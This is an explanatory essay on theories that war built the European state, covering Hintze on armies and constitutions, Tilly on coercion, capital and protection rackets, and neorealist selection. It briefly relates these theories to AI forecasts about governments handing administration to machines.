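# War-driven state formation and neorealist selection among states

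## How is rivalry between states supposed to force them to change?

War-driven state formation is the theory, from historical sociology, that European rulers built the modern state, with its tax offices, standing armies and salaried officials, largely to fight one another. Neorealism is the theory, from international relations, that states come to resemble one another because they all face the same danger and have no higher authority to turn to. The two theories share a claim, referred to here as the compulsion argument, that a state that neglects whatever makes its rivals stronger will suffer for it, so in the long run rulers have little real choice about how they govern.

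Some AI forecasters now reason the same way. They expect that governments will have to hand administration and military command to machines because rival governments will. Whether history supports them depends on how well the older arguments explain what happened in Europe, in ancient China and in Cold War military command.

In a lecture in Dresden in February 1906, the German historian Otto Hintze (1861–1940) argued that all state organization began as organization for war, and that pressure from outside has shaped the inner structure of states more than class struggle has. Hintze's *Organización Militar y Organización del Estado* (2006) gives the lecture in Spanish translation. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the American sociologist Charles Tilly described rulers who wanted only to beat their competitors. They needed men and money to do it, and in the course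 of finding them set up the offices that became the national state, which none of them had planned. Social scientists call such theories "bellicist" and, according to a 2013 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, usually reduce Tilly's argument to "more war, more state", which fits his early work better than his later books. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013) started from the international system instead. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that states must imitate their successful rivals or fall behind.

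### What the words mean

Most of this literature takes its idea of the state from the German sociologist Max Weber. Hendrik Spruyt's *War, Trade, and State Formation* (2007) starts from a version of Weber's definition, in which a state is an organization that controls a territory and whose staff successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate force there. The encyclopedia article *State and Bureaucracy* explains that, under this definition, force inside the territory is legitimate only if the state permits or prescribes it, and only the state makes treaties, declares war and regulates the border. Tilly drops the word "legitimate". He defines national states as relatively centralized organizations whose officials "more or less successfully" control the main means of violence over a large, continuous territory. The phrase "more or less" is useful for history because it makes statehood a matter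 of degree, so a sixteenth-century king who shared the use of force with armed lords and licensed pirates still had some statehood.

A bureaucracy is an administration of salaried, appointed officials who follow written rules within a hierarchy. The London Review of Books' review of *Birth of the Leviathan*, a history of European state-building by Thomas Ertman, quotes a phrase that catches the main point, "the separation of office from the person of the officeholder". An official who bought his post, or who means to leave it to his son, does not belong to a bureaucracy in this sense, however much paper he handles. (Weber also thought bureaucracy technically superior to every earlier kind of administration, which is a further claim.)

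State capacity is a government's ability to tax, to administer and to enforce its decisions. A state can have recognized borders without much of it. In Europe, as Spruyt notes, territorial states appeared several centuries before high-capacity administrations, and many countries that became independent in the twentieth century have undisputed sovereignty but very weak administrations.

In international relations, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states, and does not imply disorder. Two neighbouring states that have been at peace for a century still live in anarchy, because neither could call on a higher authority for protection if the other attacked.

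### The argument in steps

Stripped down, the compulsion argument runs as follows.

1. Some states adopt a practice that gives them an advantage over their rivals.
2. The advantage is big enough to decide conflicts between states.
3. States without the practice therefore lose those conflicts, and with them territory, wealth or independence.
4. After enough conflicts, every state that survives has the practice.

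The standard illustration is the end of feudal warfare, which Spruyt summarizes. A medieval king fought with armoured horsemen who owed him personal service, normally forty days a year. By some calculations, equipping one of them took the labour of about 500 commoners. From the early fourteenth century, massed infantry, as at Courtrai, and English longbowmen, as at Agincourt, began to beat such cavalry. A foot soldier cost far less than a knight, but an army needed many more of them and had to pay them, and by the end of the Hundred Years War the French crown was moving toward a permanent force. Siege guns then helped the Ottomans take Constantinople in 1453, and a new and very expensive style of fortress was developed to withstand such guns. Rulers needed central revenue to pay for all this, and people to collect it. Those who raised the money did better in battle and took land from their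 neighbours, who then had more reason to raise it too.

Tilly disputes part of that chronology. He argues that sieges with infantry and artillery became the usual way to take fortified cities only in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, too late for guns to explain why viable states grew larger. But he accepts its main claim, that from about 1500, princes who built the costly kinds of army could and did conquer new territory.

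The steps start with a practice that already exists somewhere and leave its origin unexplained. Spruyt warns against filling this gap by explaining an institution's origin by its later success. When the feudal order broke down, nobody knew which arrangement would win, and Europe contained would-be universal empires, city-states, leagues of cities, the Swiss confederation and the Dutch United Provinces, an odd hybrid. People chose among such forms for many reasons, often without knowing the consequences, and competition could act only on the forms they had already created.

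A second, more important gap is that every surviving state could have the practice even if no state had ever changed its ways. They could also all have it because every state changed, or because every ruler wanted it for reasons unrelated to other states.

### Selection, emulation and motives at home

Selection is change in a population of states, in which some kinds survive or grow while others shrink or vanish. It does not require rulers to be intelligent. John Mearsheimer's *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) interprets Waltz this way. Waltz disliked the assumption that states are rational, and on Mearsheimer's reading his theory predicts that many of them will ignore the balance of power and act unwisely. States that conform to successful practice tend to rise, and the rest "fall by the wayside".

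The literature is often vague about how harsh selection has to be. In what Spruyt calls the strong form of selection, a given environment eliminates every type but one. He doubts that this happens often. It is rare even in biology, where odd and inefficient designs survive in niches. In politics, entrenched interests and makeshift repairs keep old institutions going long after a better design has appeared nearby.

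Emulation is deliberate copying by a state that survives. It requires rulers to notice what worked, understand it and be able to carry it out at home. Realists commonly mix emulation with selection, and Waltz added socialization, his term for the process by which states come to conform to the common practices of their system. Some sociologists, in an account Spruyt also describes, explain copying without reference to war, arguing that new governments model themselves on existing ones to be accepted as proper states. A ministry or general staff set up for that reason need not make the state stronger, so such institutions could spread across the world without providing the advantage that the compulsion argument assumes.

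Rulers also have reasons at home to change how they govern. Tilly distinguishes "war making", the removal of rivals abroad, from "state making" in a narrow sense, the removal of rivals inside the territory. Before the French Revolution, every European government relied on local magnates to rule for it, and those magnates had armed followers and might join a rebellion. A king had good reason to want them disarmed even when no foreign army threatened him. The Tudors broke up the great lords' private bands and razed their fortresses. In France, Louis XIII and his minister Richelieu began pulling down the castles of rebel lords in the 1620s. Eventually governments had paid officials and police under the crown's orders and no longer needed the magnates' help.

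Even in a world without war, a ruler would have reasons besides repression to build an administration. Merchants wanted uniform weights, sound coinage and written law, and kings wanted them too, because orderly trade was easier to tax. Dincecco and Wang (2022), in *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy*, list domestic peace and material prosperity among the things a capable state can bring.

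In practice the motives overlap, and it can be hard to tell which one caused a change. The Great Elector of Brandenburg-Prussia and the landed nobles, the Junkers, allied in the face of mortal threats from Sweden, Austria and Russia, but Spruyt recounts that they also used the alliance to bind the peasants in a second serfdom. Governments, Tilly writes, "commonly simulate, stimulate, or even fabricate threats of external war", since a frightened population pays more readily. So when a minister says that foreign rivalry leaves no choice, he may be describing a real constraint or justifying a policy he already wanted.

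In an invented example, three rival kingdoms, Arle, Borne and Cask, rely on local lords who collect the taxes and keep half. The king of Arle replaces his lords with salaried collectors. With the extra money, he can keep an army in the field all year, while the other two kingdoms can do so only for the summer.

Suppose first that only selection operates, and that the kings of Borne and Cask learn nothing. Twenty years later Arle and Borne go to war, and Arle conquers Borne. Cask lies behind high mountains and nobody invades it, so its lords are still collecting the taxes two centuries later. Arle's way of collecting taxes spreads only as fast as conquest does, and kingdoms that armies cannot easily reach do not adopt it.

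Change is faster with emulation. After Borne loses a single province, its king hires a retired official from Arle and has his own collectors within ten years. The king of Cask, who has only heard about the war, does the same despite his kingdom's mountains. The kingdom that doesn't change is now one where copying fails, perhaps because an assembly of lords can refuse the king's reform.

If the kings act because of affairs at home, the order in which they adopt may be unrelated to the danger they face. Cask, the safest of the three, could go first because its king has just put down a revolt and the lords can no longer resist him. The exception might be a king who owns a silver mine and hardly needs taxes, or one who owes his throne to the lords.

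In all three versions, a traveller who arrived two hundred years later would find salaried collectors nearly everywhere, and could not tell from that alone why they were there. He would need to know the dates, the order in which the kingdoms changed and, above all, the exceptions. The cause also matters in practice. A lasting peace among the three kings would have stopped conquest and probably slowed copying, but a king who wanted collectors in order to break the power of his own lords would still have hired them.

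### When rivalry compels

A government is tempted to adopt a practice that would help it, but rivalry forces it to do so only if the state would otherwise lose its independence or suffer a loss nearly as serious. Four conditions must all be met for rivalry to force a state to change.

For rivalry to force states to adopt a practice, the practice must give them a large advantage, and they must face frequent and severe tests of it. If a state has a chance *w* of fighting a serious war in a given decade, and such a war has a chance *d* of destroying it, its chance of lasting a century is (1 − *wd*)¹⁰. In another invented example, a hundred states have the practice and a hundred lack it, and each has an even chance of a serious war each decade. Such a war destroys one in twenty of the states with the practice and one in five of those without. After a century, about 78 of the first group and 35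 of the second remain. Selection is heavy, yet nearly a third of the survivors still lack the practice. If the chance of a serious war is only one in ten per decade, about 95 and 82 remain, and a government could reasonably decide to risk going without the practice.

Rivalry put states in early modern Europe under severe pressure. Spruyt notes that many of the great powers were continuously at war or on a war footing between 1500 and 1700. Hintze found the opposite in imperial Rome. Once the empire had absorbed the whole civilized world around it, no neighbour could match it, its frontier wars no longer threatened its survival, and the outside pressure that had driven its conquests eased.

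Rivalry also forces a state to adopt a practice only if the state can't get the same security by other means. Spruyt, drawing on Brian Downing, gives examples of such means, including money from colonies or allies and terrain such as the Swiss mountains. The sea let Britain defend itself with a navy, while continental powers needed large standing armies. Wealth helped too. Tilly observes that Denmark, at the entrance to the Baltic, could live well off customs duties, and that England drew on a rich commercial economy with a fairly small tax apparatus, while poorer Brandenburg-Prussia had to build an immense one to keep up with its larger neighbours. He thought that before the twentieth century a state that neglected war was likely to disappear. After that, a patron could arm it, and the clients of the United States and the Soviet Union put much less effort into making war than their survival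 would once have required.

The last condition is an ability to copy. According to the London Review of Books, Poland and Hungary faced grave military threats, but with few and temporary exceptions their kings failed to centralize. The nobles controlled the counties and the national assemblies, and they used the crown's weakness to extract more privileges. Such threats may well destroy a state, and so change which states remain, but they cannot make a government adopt a reform that powerful people at home can block.

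## What did Otto Hintze say that armies do to constitutions?

The European states that Hintze studied fought one another for centuries, yet they developed different kinds of government. In the eighteenth century the kings of France and Prussia levied taxes and raised troops without the consent of a national assembly, which historians call absolutism, while the king of Great Britain needed Parliament's consent for both. Hintze offered an explanation of this difference in a 1906 lecture whose English title is "Military Organization and the Organization of the State". His theory is mainly about the form of government, meaning who decides and who can refuse, and only secondarily about state capacity. The two can vary separately, since an absolute king may fail to collect his taxes and a parliament may vote for very heavy ones.

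Many of Hintze's contemporaries, especially Marxists, explained constitutions by class struggle. Hintze thought that treating class struggle as the only force in history was one-sided, exaggerated and therefore false. He pointed out that pressure from abroad had often suppressed quarrels at home or forced the parties to settle them. But he still included class in his explanation. In the ancient world, citizen infantry replaced nobles who fought on horseback or from chariots. Sparta's social order then became rigid and the state stopped growing. Rome was more flexible, and kept extending political rights to new groups because it needed more and more soldiers. Hintze attributed Rome's rise to both outside pressure and inner flexibility, so even in 1906 he did not think outside pressure was enough.

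He also disagreed with the English sociologist Herbert Spencer, who had divided societies into a military type, centralized and coercive, and an industrial type, free and self-governing, and who expected the industrial type to win. Hintze accepted the two types as extremes between which real states move. But he saw no decline in states' readiness for war, even though trade had grown enormously over four thousand years. He also disliked Spencer's habit of pulling examples from all over history and ethnology. Hintze confined himself to one continuous case, the Latin and Germanic peoples since the decline of Rome, but he concluded that throughout history the needs of attack and defence have chiefly determined how states are organized.

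The idea that a state's position abroad shapes its order at home goes back to the German historian Leopold von Ranke (1795–1886). Ranke held that a state must arrange its internal affairs to assert its independence, a doctrine that later German historians called the primacy of foreign policy. The doctrine does not specify which arrangements a state will choose. Hintze adopted the answer of the Cambridge historian J. R. Seeley (1834–1895), who held that liberty in a state varies inversely with the military pressure on its frontiers. If enemies can march in at any time, the ruler wants a large permanent army and the money to pay for it, and an assembly that can withhold the money seems to endanger everyone. People protected by a sea or a mountain range can argue with less risk.

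### Prussia

Hintze's main example of the military state was Prussia. When Frederick William, the Great Elector, inherited Brandenburg in 1640, he ruled scattered territories. Cleves lay on the lower Rhine, Brandenburg around Berlin, and the duchy of Prussia on the Baltic, with other rulers' land in between. Macmillan's *Brandenburg-Prussia*, a textbook page, stresses how meager his resources were. Foreign armies had plundered Brandenburg during the Thirty Years' War (1618–48), and he could not stop them. Each territory had its own estates, an assembly in which nobles and towns voted taxes. The estates of one territory saw little reason to pay for another's defence.

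Hintze observed that the elector of Brandenburg joined his lands into a single state only after a struggle with the estates over the army's upkeep, and that eighteenth-century Prussia rested more on its army than on its disconnected territories. In 1653 the Brandenburg estates granted the elector 530,000 thalers over six years for an army, and in return he confirmed the nobles' authority over their peasants. War between Sweden and Poland broke out two years later. He enlarged the army, taxed well beyond the grant, and kept part of the force after the peace of 1660. When the estates of the duchy of Prussia resisted, he went to Königsberg with troops and imprisoned a leader of the opposition.

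The army also needed administrators. In an essay of 1910, Hintze traced much of modern administration to one kind of official, the commissary. An old-style officeholder had a legal right to his post, and law or custom fixed his duties. A commissary held only a commission for a particular task, which the ruler could change or cancel at any time. He had no local privileges to defend, and a king could send him into a province to do what its own officials would not. Hintze found the same pattern in France, where the intendants, the crown's agents in the provinces, had begun as commissaries.

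In Prussia, war commissaries at first checked that the soldiers on a regiment's payroll existed, and arranged their wages, food and quarters. The money came from a tax on the countryside and an excise on goods in the towns. Before long the commissaries were assessing and collecting these taxes in place of the estates' officials. Because an excise yields more when trade is brisk, they had a reason to supervise markets, crafts and prices. By the early eighteenth century a royal tax commissioner was giving orders to the councils of the towns in his district. The change went less far in the countryside, where the district official, the *Landrat*, was usually a local noble who represented his neighbours as well as the king.

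Prussia now had two financial administrations, one for the army's taxes and one for the income from the crown's own estates, and they quarrelled constantly. King Frederick William I merged them in 1723 into the General Directory, with a "war and domains chamber" under it in each province. Hintze noted that every minister was also a minister of war and every tax councillor a war councillor, titles that still reflected the body's origins. Former officers became provincial councillors and even ministers, while retired sergeants and disabled veterans filled as many of the lower posts as possible. Even in peacetime the army could take three-quarters of public spending, when 20 or 30 per cent was normal elsewhere.

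The army helped to produce absolutism because its costs gave the ruler a reason to push the estates aside and its soldiers made resistance hopeless. Hintze thought absolutism also rested on an exchange with the nobles, who kept their social privileges and supplied the officers. From 1733 each regiment had its own recruiting district, or canton. Peasants from the canton trained for about two months a year and spent the rest at home on leave, so the captain saved their wages and the landowner kept his labourers for the harvest. A peasant's landlord and his company officer often belonged to the same noble family.

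Later historians have doubted that early modern states were this bureaucratic. According to *From universal Christianity to the sovereign western state*, scholars first voiced reservations at a congress in Rome in 1955, and later research entirely disproved the picture of a state that forced reluctant elites to pay for ever more coercion. Patronage networks ran throughout its offices. This is a good reason not to think of Prussian officials as Weber's ideal bureaucrats, but it weakens Hintze's sequence of events less, because he had himself described the bargain with the nobles and pointed out that a Prussian captain received a lump sum for his company and never had to account for it.

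The Thirty Years' War may also have helped rulers by weakening the landed nobility, an effect that has little to do with frontiers. In *Shifting Elites*, Bosshart and Weigand (2023) compared places within the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of German territories that included Brandenburg. Where the war had hit harder, the number of state posts and the size of the military grew more after 1648. They attribute this to the nobility's weaker position in bargaining with the ruler. Danger from abroad gives a prince a motive to build up his administration, but a weakened nobility would make the work easier even if the danger had passed. Prussia had both, so its history alone can't show how much each contributed.

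### England

Hintze thought England developed differently from the continent mainly because of its external situation. Protected by the sea, it did not need a large standing army, and without one it did not develop absolutism. In his summary, "absolutism and militarism" went together on the continent, as self-government and the militia did in England.

The English militia was much older than the wars of the seventeenth century. In the 1180s Henry II had ordered free men to keep weapons according to their property, and Hintze regarded this as part of the system of local self-government that took shape under the same king. The French crown tried something similar in the fifteenth century with companies of peasant archers. They proved unreliable, and it seemed dangerous to arm the countryside while lords still dominated it, so Louis XI abolished them and hired Swiss mercenaries. Hintze explained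 the contrast by social conditions, since feudalism had never entirely displaced free landholders in England and serfdom was weaker there. He therefore attributed English liberty only partly to the sea.

He also argued that the kind of armed force matters because an army spreads through the whole state and gives it a military character, and its commander can use it at home. A fleet is of little use against an "internal enemy". After the Revolution of 1688, England kept a small standing army, but it was legal only as long as Parliament renewed its approval every year. The navy and the militia needed no annual approval because nobody expected the king to overthrow the constitution with them.

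The events of the 1640s partly bear this out. In *A Millennium of European State Formation*, a review essay on theories of the state, Stuurman (1995) writes that England's island position made it possible to do without a standing army, and that the absence of one was an important precondition for Parliament's victory over the crown. Parliament then raised its own army, which purged Parliament in 1648. But Stuurman also finds that foreign war mattered only marginally in England between 1640 and 1688, and that religion had its own role in the revolution. England's island position can explain why Charles I had so few soldiers, but not why so many of his subjects were ready to fight him.

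Hintze expected the contrast between land powers and sea powers to soften. He thought navies depended on trade, industry and technology and allied themselves with progressive forces, so the growth of fleets might eventually change political life altogether. Germany soon had the second-largest navy in the world, but it also kept its army, and its chancellor answered to the emperor rather than to parliament until the last weeks of the First World War. Hintze had defended the Prussian crown's refusal, in the constitutional conflict of 1862–66, to let the army depend on changing parliamentary majorities. He thought a continental power could not risk that. By then he was using the argument from outside pressure to justify keeping an existing government in place as well as to explain how it had arisen.

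### Britain's tax state

In *The Sinews of Power* (1989), the historian John Brewer showed that eighteenth-century Britain had a substantial state. Hintze's contrast had encouraged historians to think of it as a country with liberty and not much of a state. The government paid for about 116,000 soldiers and sailors in an average year of the war of 1689–97, and for about 190,000 during the American War of Independence. Annual tax revenue rose between the two wars from around £3.6 million to £12 million. The national debt grew from under £17 million in 1697 to more than £240 million in 1783.

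The excise, which taxed goods such as beer, raised much of the revenue. It had about 1,200 full-time employees in 1690 and about 4,900 in the early 1780s. Excisemen trained for the job, drew salaries, walked fixed rounds to measure brewers' vats, and kept records that their supervisors checked. They came closer to Weber's idea of an official than most servants of the French king did, and they worked under a parliament. According to the London Review of Books's summary of Brewer's case, a navy and the taxation of commerce each need a large and sophisticated bureaucracy, just as an army does.

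Eighteenth-century Britain did not become more absolutist as its wars grew, as it should have if war pressure dictated absolutism. Parliament's consent was an advantage in war, because the government could pledge to its lenders the taxes that Parliament had voted. According to the London Review of Books, the French and Prussian systems of taxation and credit were no match for Britain's. Hintze could still reply that Britain fought mostly overseas and on other people's territory, and that Parliament had already won by the time the expensive wars began in 1689. That reply is consistent with his point about the sea, but it also implies that war can make a state much stronger without changing its form of government.

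### The older assemblies

Late in life, in essays of 1930 and 1931, Hintze revised his theory to give much more weight to the representative institutions that medieval Europe had before the age of standing armies. The empire of Charlemagne and his successors had covered what is now France, western Germany and northern Italy. When it broke up, feudal lords destroyed the old county organization there. On its fringes, in England, Scandinavia, Poland and Hungary, counties went on governing themselves, and the national assemblies that later grew out of them were sturdier. He kept rivalry between states in the theory but now gave equal attention to the division of power within them. *Why Europe*, a recent book that takes up his ideas, calls the combination "power pluralism between and within political units".

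The American sociologist Thomas Ertman prefers Hintze's later explanation, which his chapter *Otto Hintze, Stein Rokkan and Charles Tilly's Theory of European State-building* (2017) treats as more nuanced than the early one that inspired Tilly. In *Birth of the Leviathan* (1997), Ertman had already separated two distinctions that Hintze's Prussian example combines: whether a ruler was absolute or had to share power with an assembly, and whether the administration was bureaucratic or patrimonial, with officials owning their posts or running them for private profit. All four combinations of these traits existed in the eighteenth century.

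| | Patrimonial administration | Bureaucratic administration |
|---|---|---|
| **Absolutist** | France, Spain, Portugal, Italian states | German states, Denmark |
| **Constitutional** | Poland, Hungary | Britain, Sweden |

Medieval local government decides between the rows of this table. In the old Carolingian lands, nobles, clergy and towns sat in separate chambers, and a ruler could overcome them fairly easily. Assemblies that had grown out of self-governing counties brought the different orders together and could hold out against him. War has no part in this step of the argument, which is a large departure from the Hintze of 1906. (Denmark is awkward for it, since it belongs to the Scandinavian fringe and became absolutist anyway.)

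Ertman explains the difference between the columns by the timing of war. The rulers of France, Spain and Italy faced sustained military competition as early as the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. They built their administrations with the models available, chiefly the church benefice, in which an office was also a piece of property, and they borrowed from the men who collected their taxes. These arrangements worked well at the time, but later kings could not get rid of them because too many people had invested in them. German princes came under the same pressure only after about 1450, when they could hire university-trained jurists and use better financial techniques. Among the constitutional states, Ertman distinguishes those where the administration came before the assembly from those where it came after. England had a centralized administration two centuries before it had a Parliament,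 so Parliament could not prevent it and worked on cleaning it up instead. In Poland and Hungary the assemblies came first, and they blocked the rulers' attempts to build a centralized administration.

The political scientist Brian Downing gives war more of its old importance. *The Military Revolution and Political Change* (Downing 2020, first published in 1992) begins with the constitutional arrangements of late medieval western Europe and asks what happened to them when large standing armies replaced small feudal levies. According to Stuurman, Downing finds that, in general, heavy mobilization of a country's resources for war favours absolutism over constitutional government. The dates support him, since representative assemblies appeared all over Europe well before the military changes of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries and generally grew weaker during them.

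The Dutch Republic is a hard case for Seeley's rule about frontiers, because it fought Spain on land for most of eighty years and never became an absolute monarchy. Downing's version allows for this, because the Dutch had trade to tax, fields they could flood, and allies. Sweden also fought on a grand scale in the Thirty Years' War, but French subsidies and the occupied parts of Germany covered much of the cost. On this view, an exposed frontier endangers an assembly mainly when the ruler has to extract men and money from his own subjects. The Polish nobles would not let their king do that. They kept their assembly, but Prussia, Austria and Russia divided up what was left of the country in 1795.

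## How did war make states, according to Charles Tilly?

Charles Tilly (1929–2008) asked where the offices of the state came from and why Europe's many kinds of state gave way to one, whereas Hintze had asked what kind of constitution an army produces. Tilly's answer centered on the ruler's search for men and money. His 1985 essay comparing state making to organized crime gives the shortest version, though he admitted that it offered "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". He developed the theory in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), and later works such as *War Did Make States* tested it statistically.

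### Rulers as racketeers

In American speech, "protection" can mean either the shelter that a powerful friend provides or the racket in which a local strongman makes merchants pay him to avoid damage that he would do himself. Tilly calls someone a legitimate protector if he sells needed protection against a threat he did not create, and a racketeer if he also produces the threat. By this definition, a king who picks a quarrel with his neighbour and then taxes his subjects for their defence is at least partly a racketeer.

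Tilly meant his comparison of states to organized crime as history as well as satire. Sixteenth-century governments commissioned privateers, hired former bandits to raid their enemies and expected soldiers to live by plunder. When peace came, discharged sailors and soldiers turned to piracy and banditry. States became distinct from such people only slowly, by using force on a larger scale, more efficiently and with wider consent. The consent of other power-holders mattered most. Tilly took from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe the idea that an authority is legitimate when other authorities are likely to back its decisions, and added that they are more likely to back one that has a great deal of force.

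Tilly repeats an example that the economic historian Frederic Lane used to show how protection can be profitable. A prince spends 50 million pounds on holding off foreign enemies and keeping his subjects in line, and he collects 75 million in taxes. Lane called the remaining 25 million "tribute". A merchant who pays 10 pounds in tax for safe access to a market, while his foreign competitors pay their own princes 15, has an advantage of 5 pounds, which Lane called a "protection rent". Costs and tribute also depend on who owns the government. Citizens who owned it would want both to be low, while a king would want as much tribute as possible. Officials or officers who ran it for themselves would also keep costs high, because the costs include their own wages.

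Tilly thought Lane's treatment of taxpayers as customers was too generous, since they could hardly refuse the service. He also thought Lane had failed to distinguish between several uses of force.

### The by-product

Tilly divided what rulers do with organized force into four activities.

| Activity | Aim | Organizations it left behind |
|---|---|---|
| War making | Remove or neutralize rivals abroad | Armies, navies, supply services |
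| State making | Remove or neutralize rivals at home | Policing and surveillance |
| Protection | Remove or neutralize the enemies of the ruler's clients | Courts and representative assemblies |
| Extraction | Obtain the means for the other three | Tax and accounting offices |

In Tilly's idealized sequence, a great lord wins enough wars to dominate a large territory. His army needs recruits, weapons, food, lodging and transport, and he takes them, or the money to buy them, from the people who live there. Other lords in the territory obstruct this, so he has to subdue them or buy them off. He sets up tax agencies, courts and police to do this work, and they make it easier to pay for the next war. He also makes allies of the people who lend to him or help keep everyone else obedient, and in return he protects them against their enemies.

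The administration is a by-product of the lord's wars. This changes the compulsion argument, because rulers did not have to recognize bureaucracy as useful and choose it; they chose to raise armies, which required clerks. On Tilly's account, rivalry could therefore push a ruler into a form of government he had never considered and might have disliked.

Debt helps explain why the clerks stayed on after the wars. In September 1522, after losing Milan, Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5 per cent to carry on his war against the emperor Charles V. By 1595 the royal debt had reached 300 million francs. When Louis XIV died in 1715 it was about 3 billion, roughly eighteen years of the crown's revenue. Interest falls due in peacetime too, so taxes seldom returned to their old level. Tilly cites research on this "ratchet effect", in which public revenue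 and spending stay higher after each big war than they were before it. During the Napoleonic Wars, British taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income.

A state's administration grew with the cost of these activities, and also when resources were scarce or hard to tax, as in Prussia. Holland was rich and commercial, so it could collect high taxes with a small fiscal apparatus. The size of a bureaucracy is therefore a bad measure of a state's strength, and the state with the largest administration may be the one least able to pay for its wars.

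### Three paths to the national state

City-states, empires and kingdoms existed side by side in Europe for centuries, which suggests that war did not affect every ruler in the same way. In his 1990 book, Tilly explained this variety by how much "coercion" and "capital" rulers could draw on. Coercion meant the means of force, such as soldiers and weapons. Capital, which was concentrated in cities, meant movable wealth and the credit that merchants could supply.

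Russia took the coercion-intensive path. The tsars had land and peasants but few rich merchants to borrow from. They gave land to cavalrymen in return for service, and bound the peasants to it so that the cavalrymen could live off their labour. The law code of 1649 made the bond permanent. Raising an army from a poor countryside took a great deal of force and, in time, many officials.

Venice took the capital-intensive path. Its merchants governed the city, lent it money, built its galleys in a public shipyard and hired soldiers by contract. They needed few permanent officials to do this. As long as hired troops did much of Europe's fighting, a small, wealthy city could compete with a large kingdom.

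France is an example of what Tilly called capitalized coercion. Its kings ruled a large rural population and could also turn to great financiers, who lent to the crown and collected its taxes under contract. In Stuurman's summary, states on this path made productive use of their cities' wealth, whereas a purely coercive ruler would have controlled and exploited the cities.

Tilly argued that capitalized coercion won because war grew in scale. Once the leading powers kept large standing armies, a state needed many subjects and a commercial economy to pay for them. Venice had too few people, and Russia too little money. In a passage quoted by Duck of Minerva, Tilly wrote that the states with enough of both "set the terms for war", and the rest of Europe eventually converged on their form, the national state.

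This convergence had several mechanisms. One was selection, as when Napoleon ended Venetian independence in 1797. Another was emulation, and Tilly quotes with approval the political scientist George Modelski's observation that Peter the Great rebuilt Russia on Dutch examples. Tilly also stressed peace settlements, which the simple compulsion argument omits. From 1648 at the latest, the powers met at the end of each general war and settled the borders and rulers of the countries that had fought. Such a settlement could shape a state that had neither won a war nor copied another state.

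Tilly estimated that Europe had about 200 political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1918. The starting figure depends a lot on what counts as a state, and in 1975 he had put it at about 500. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Emergence of European States* (2018) gives a range of 80 to 500 for 1490, when Germany alone had 69 free cities, and about 30 for 1890. That means between about 63% and 94% of them disappeared. Tilly's point was that most failed. Historians who study only France and England are studying survivors, and can easily imagine that every medieval principality was becoming a national state.

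The count does not show why the others vanished, since marriage, inheritance, purchase and voluntary union also reduce the number of states. Tilly connected the decline to war by its timing, because the map changed in spurts at the end of large wars, and these wars generally left fewer states than before. The First World War was an exception, since it broke up empires and left new states from Finland to Yugoslavia. Even if war caused most of the decline, the losers may have lost because they were small rather than because they were badly administered.

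Rulers in danger had choices besides extracting more from their subjects. A reply on Duck of Minerva points out that cities formed leagues, princes signed non-aggression treaties, and dynasties spread their risks through their children. The reply argues that the difficulty of coordinating such efforts usually mattered more than the threats any leader could make, and that the true opposite of coercion is cooperation, not capital. The criticism is fair, since Tilly's theory has only two main elements, coercion and capital. These fit the Venetian merchants and Russian cavalrymen well, but they account less well for cases like the Swiss confederation, in which small communities pooled their forces.

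### Direct rule and what subjects got for it

Before the French Revolution, kings ruled indirectly, through local magnates, because they could not afford enough officials to reach every village. They dealt with the magnates case by case, crushing some and buying off others with tax exemptions, honorary offices and claims on the treasury. Tilly observes that a magnate's welfare therefore came to depend on the regime's survival.

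Direct rule, in which the ruler's own officials deal with the population, was expensive. In the 1990 book, Tilly linked its adoption to a change in armies. Between roughly 1400 and 1700, rulers relied largely on mercenaries paid with borrowed money, and needed to know little about ordinary households. From about 1700 they increasingly raised mass armies from their own populations. They now wanted recruits and taxes from every village, but local lords kept some of both. The change was most abrupt in France, where the revolutionaries abolished the old provinces and the lords' powers and divided the country into departments. From 1800, a prefect appointed in Paris governed each department. French armies then imposed similar arrangements on much of the territory they conquered.

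Tilly argues that rulers had to bargain with their subjects for the means to wage war. People who did not want to give up their money or sons could hide, refuse or revolt, and governments often found it easier to offer them something than to force them. A small concession might be to confirm a guild's privileges in return for a loan, or to replace arbitrary demands with a fixed tax. The large ones that Tilly lists are guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal, and he later added many of the public services of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Each concession limited what the government could do the next time it needed money. Resistance achieved most when part of the ruling class joined in, which is why the gentry's mobilization against Charles I changed English institutions far more than the many rebellions against the Tudors had.

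The French levy of 1793 shows how violent this bargaining could be. The Republic had recently tied political participation to military service, yet when it called for a great levy of troops that March, resistance broke out widely (Tilly 1995). The largest rising was in the western region that became known as the Vendée, and there were extensive struggles over conscription in the south. The Republic's troops killed tens of thousands of people in the Vendée before it offered the rebels peace terms in February 1795, including freedom of worship and exemption from conscription. Resistance had won the Vendéans a local exemption rather than a right for all citizens. A separate empirical literature examines whether rights and services generally came about through such bargains.

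### Does more war mean more state?

In his 1990 book, Tilly argued that war's effect on a state depended on who held the resources and on what terms they would give them up, so the same war could have different effects in Moscow and in Venice. The political scientist Daniel Nexon, in his 2013 post on Duck of Minerva, objects that readers misread the book when they take its author's best-known sentence, "war made the state, and the state made war", to mean that a country with more wars should have a more developed state. Tilly later wished he had called his subject "state transformation", because "formation" suggests that all countries follow a single path, with some further along than others.

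War can even break up a state. Early medieval rulers rewarded armed horsemen with land, which gave the horsemen the means to ignore them. Nexon therefore denies that examples of war weakening a government refute Tilly. This defence is sound, but a theory that allows war both to strengthen and to weaken states is hard to prove wrong. Nexon does accept that it would count against the theory if the net effect of war in Europe during the period was to weaken central government. He also takes seriously the political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis's doubts about whether rulers became much better at raising revenue in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. And he accepts that England's early strength owed a good deal to the working kingdom that the Normans took over in 1066, a factor that has little to do with the distribution of capital. Spruyt makes a similar point in the 2017 volume *Does War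 Make States?*, arguing that the effect of outside pressure depended on the institutions that Europe already had.

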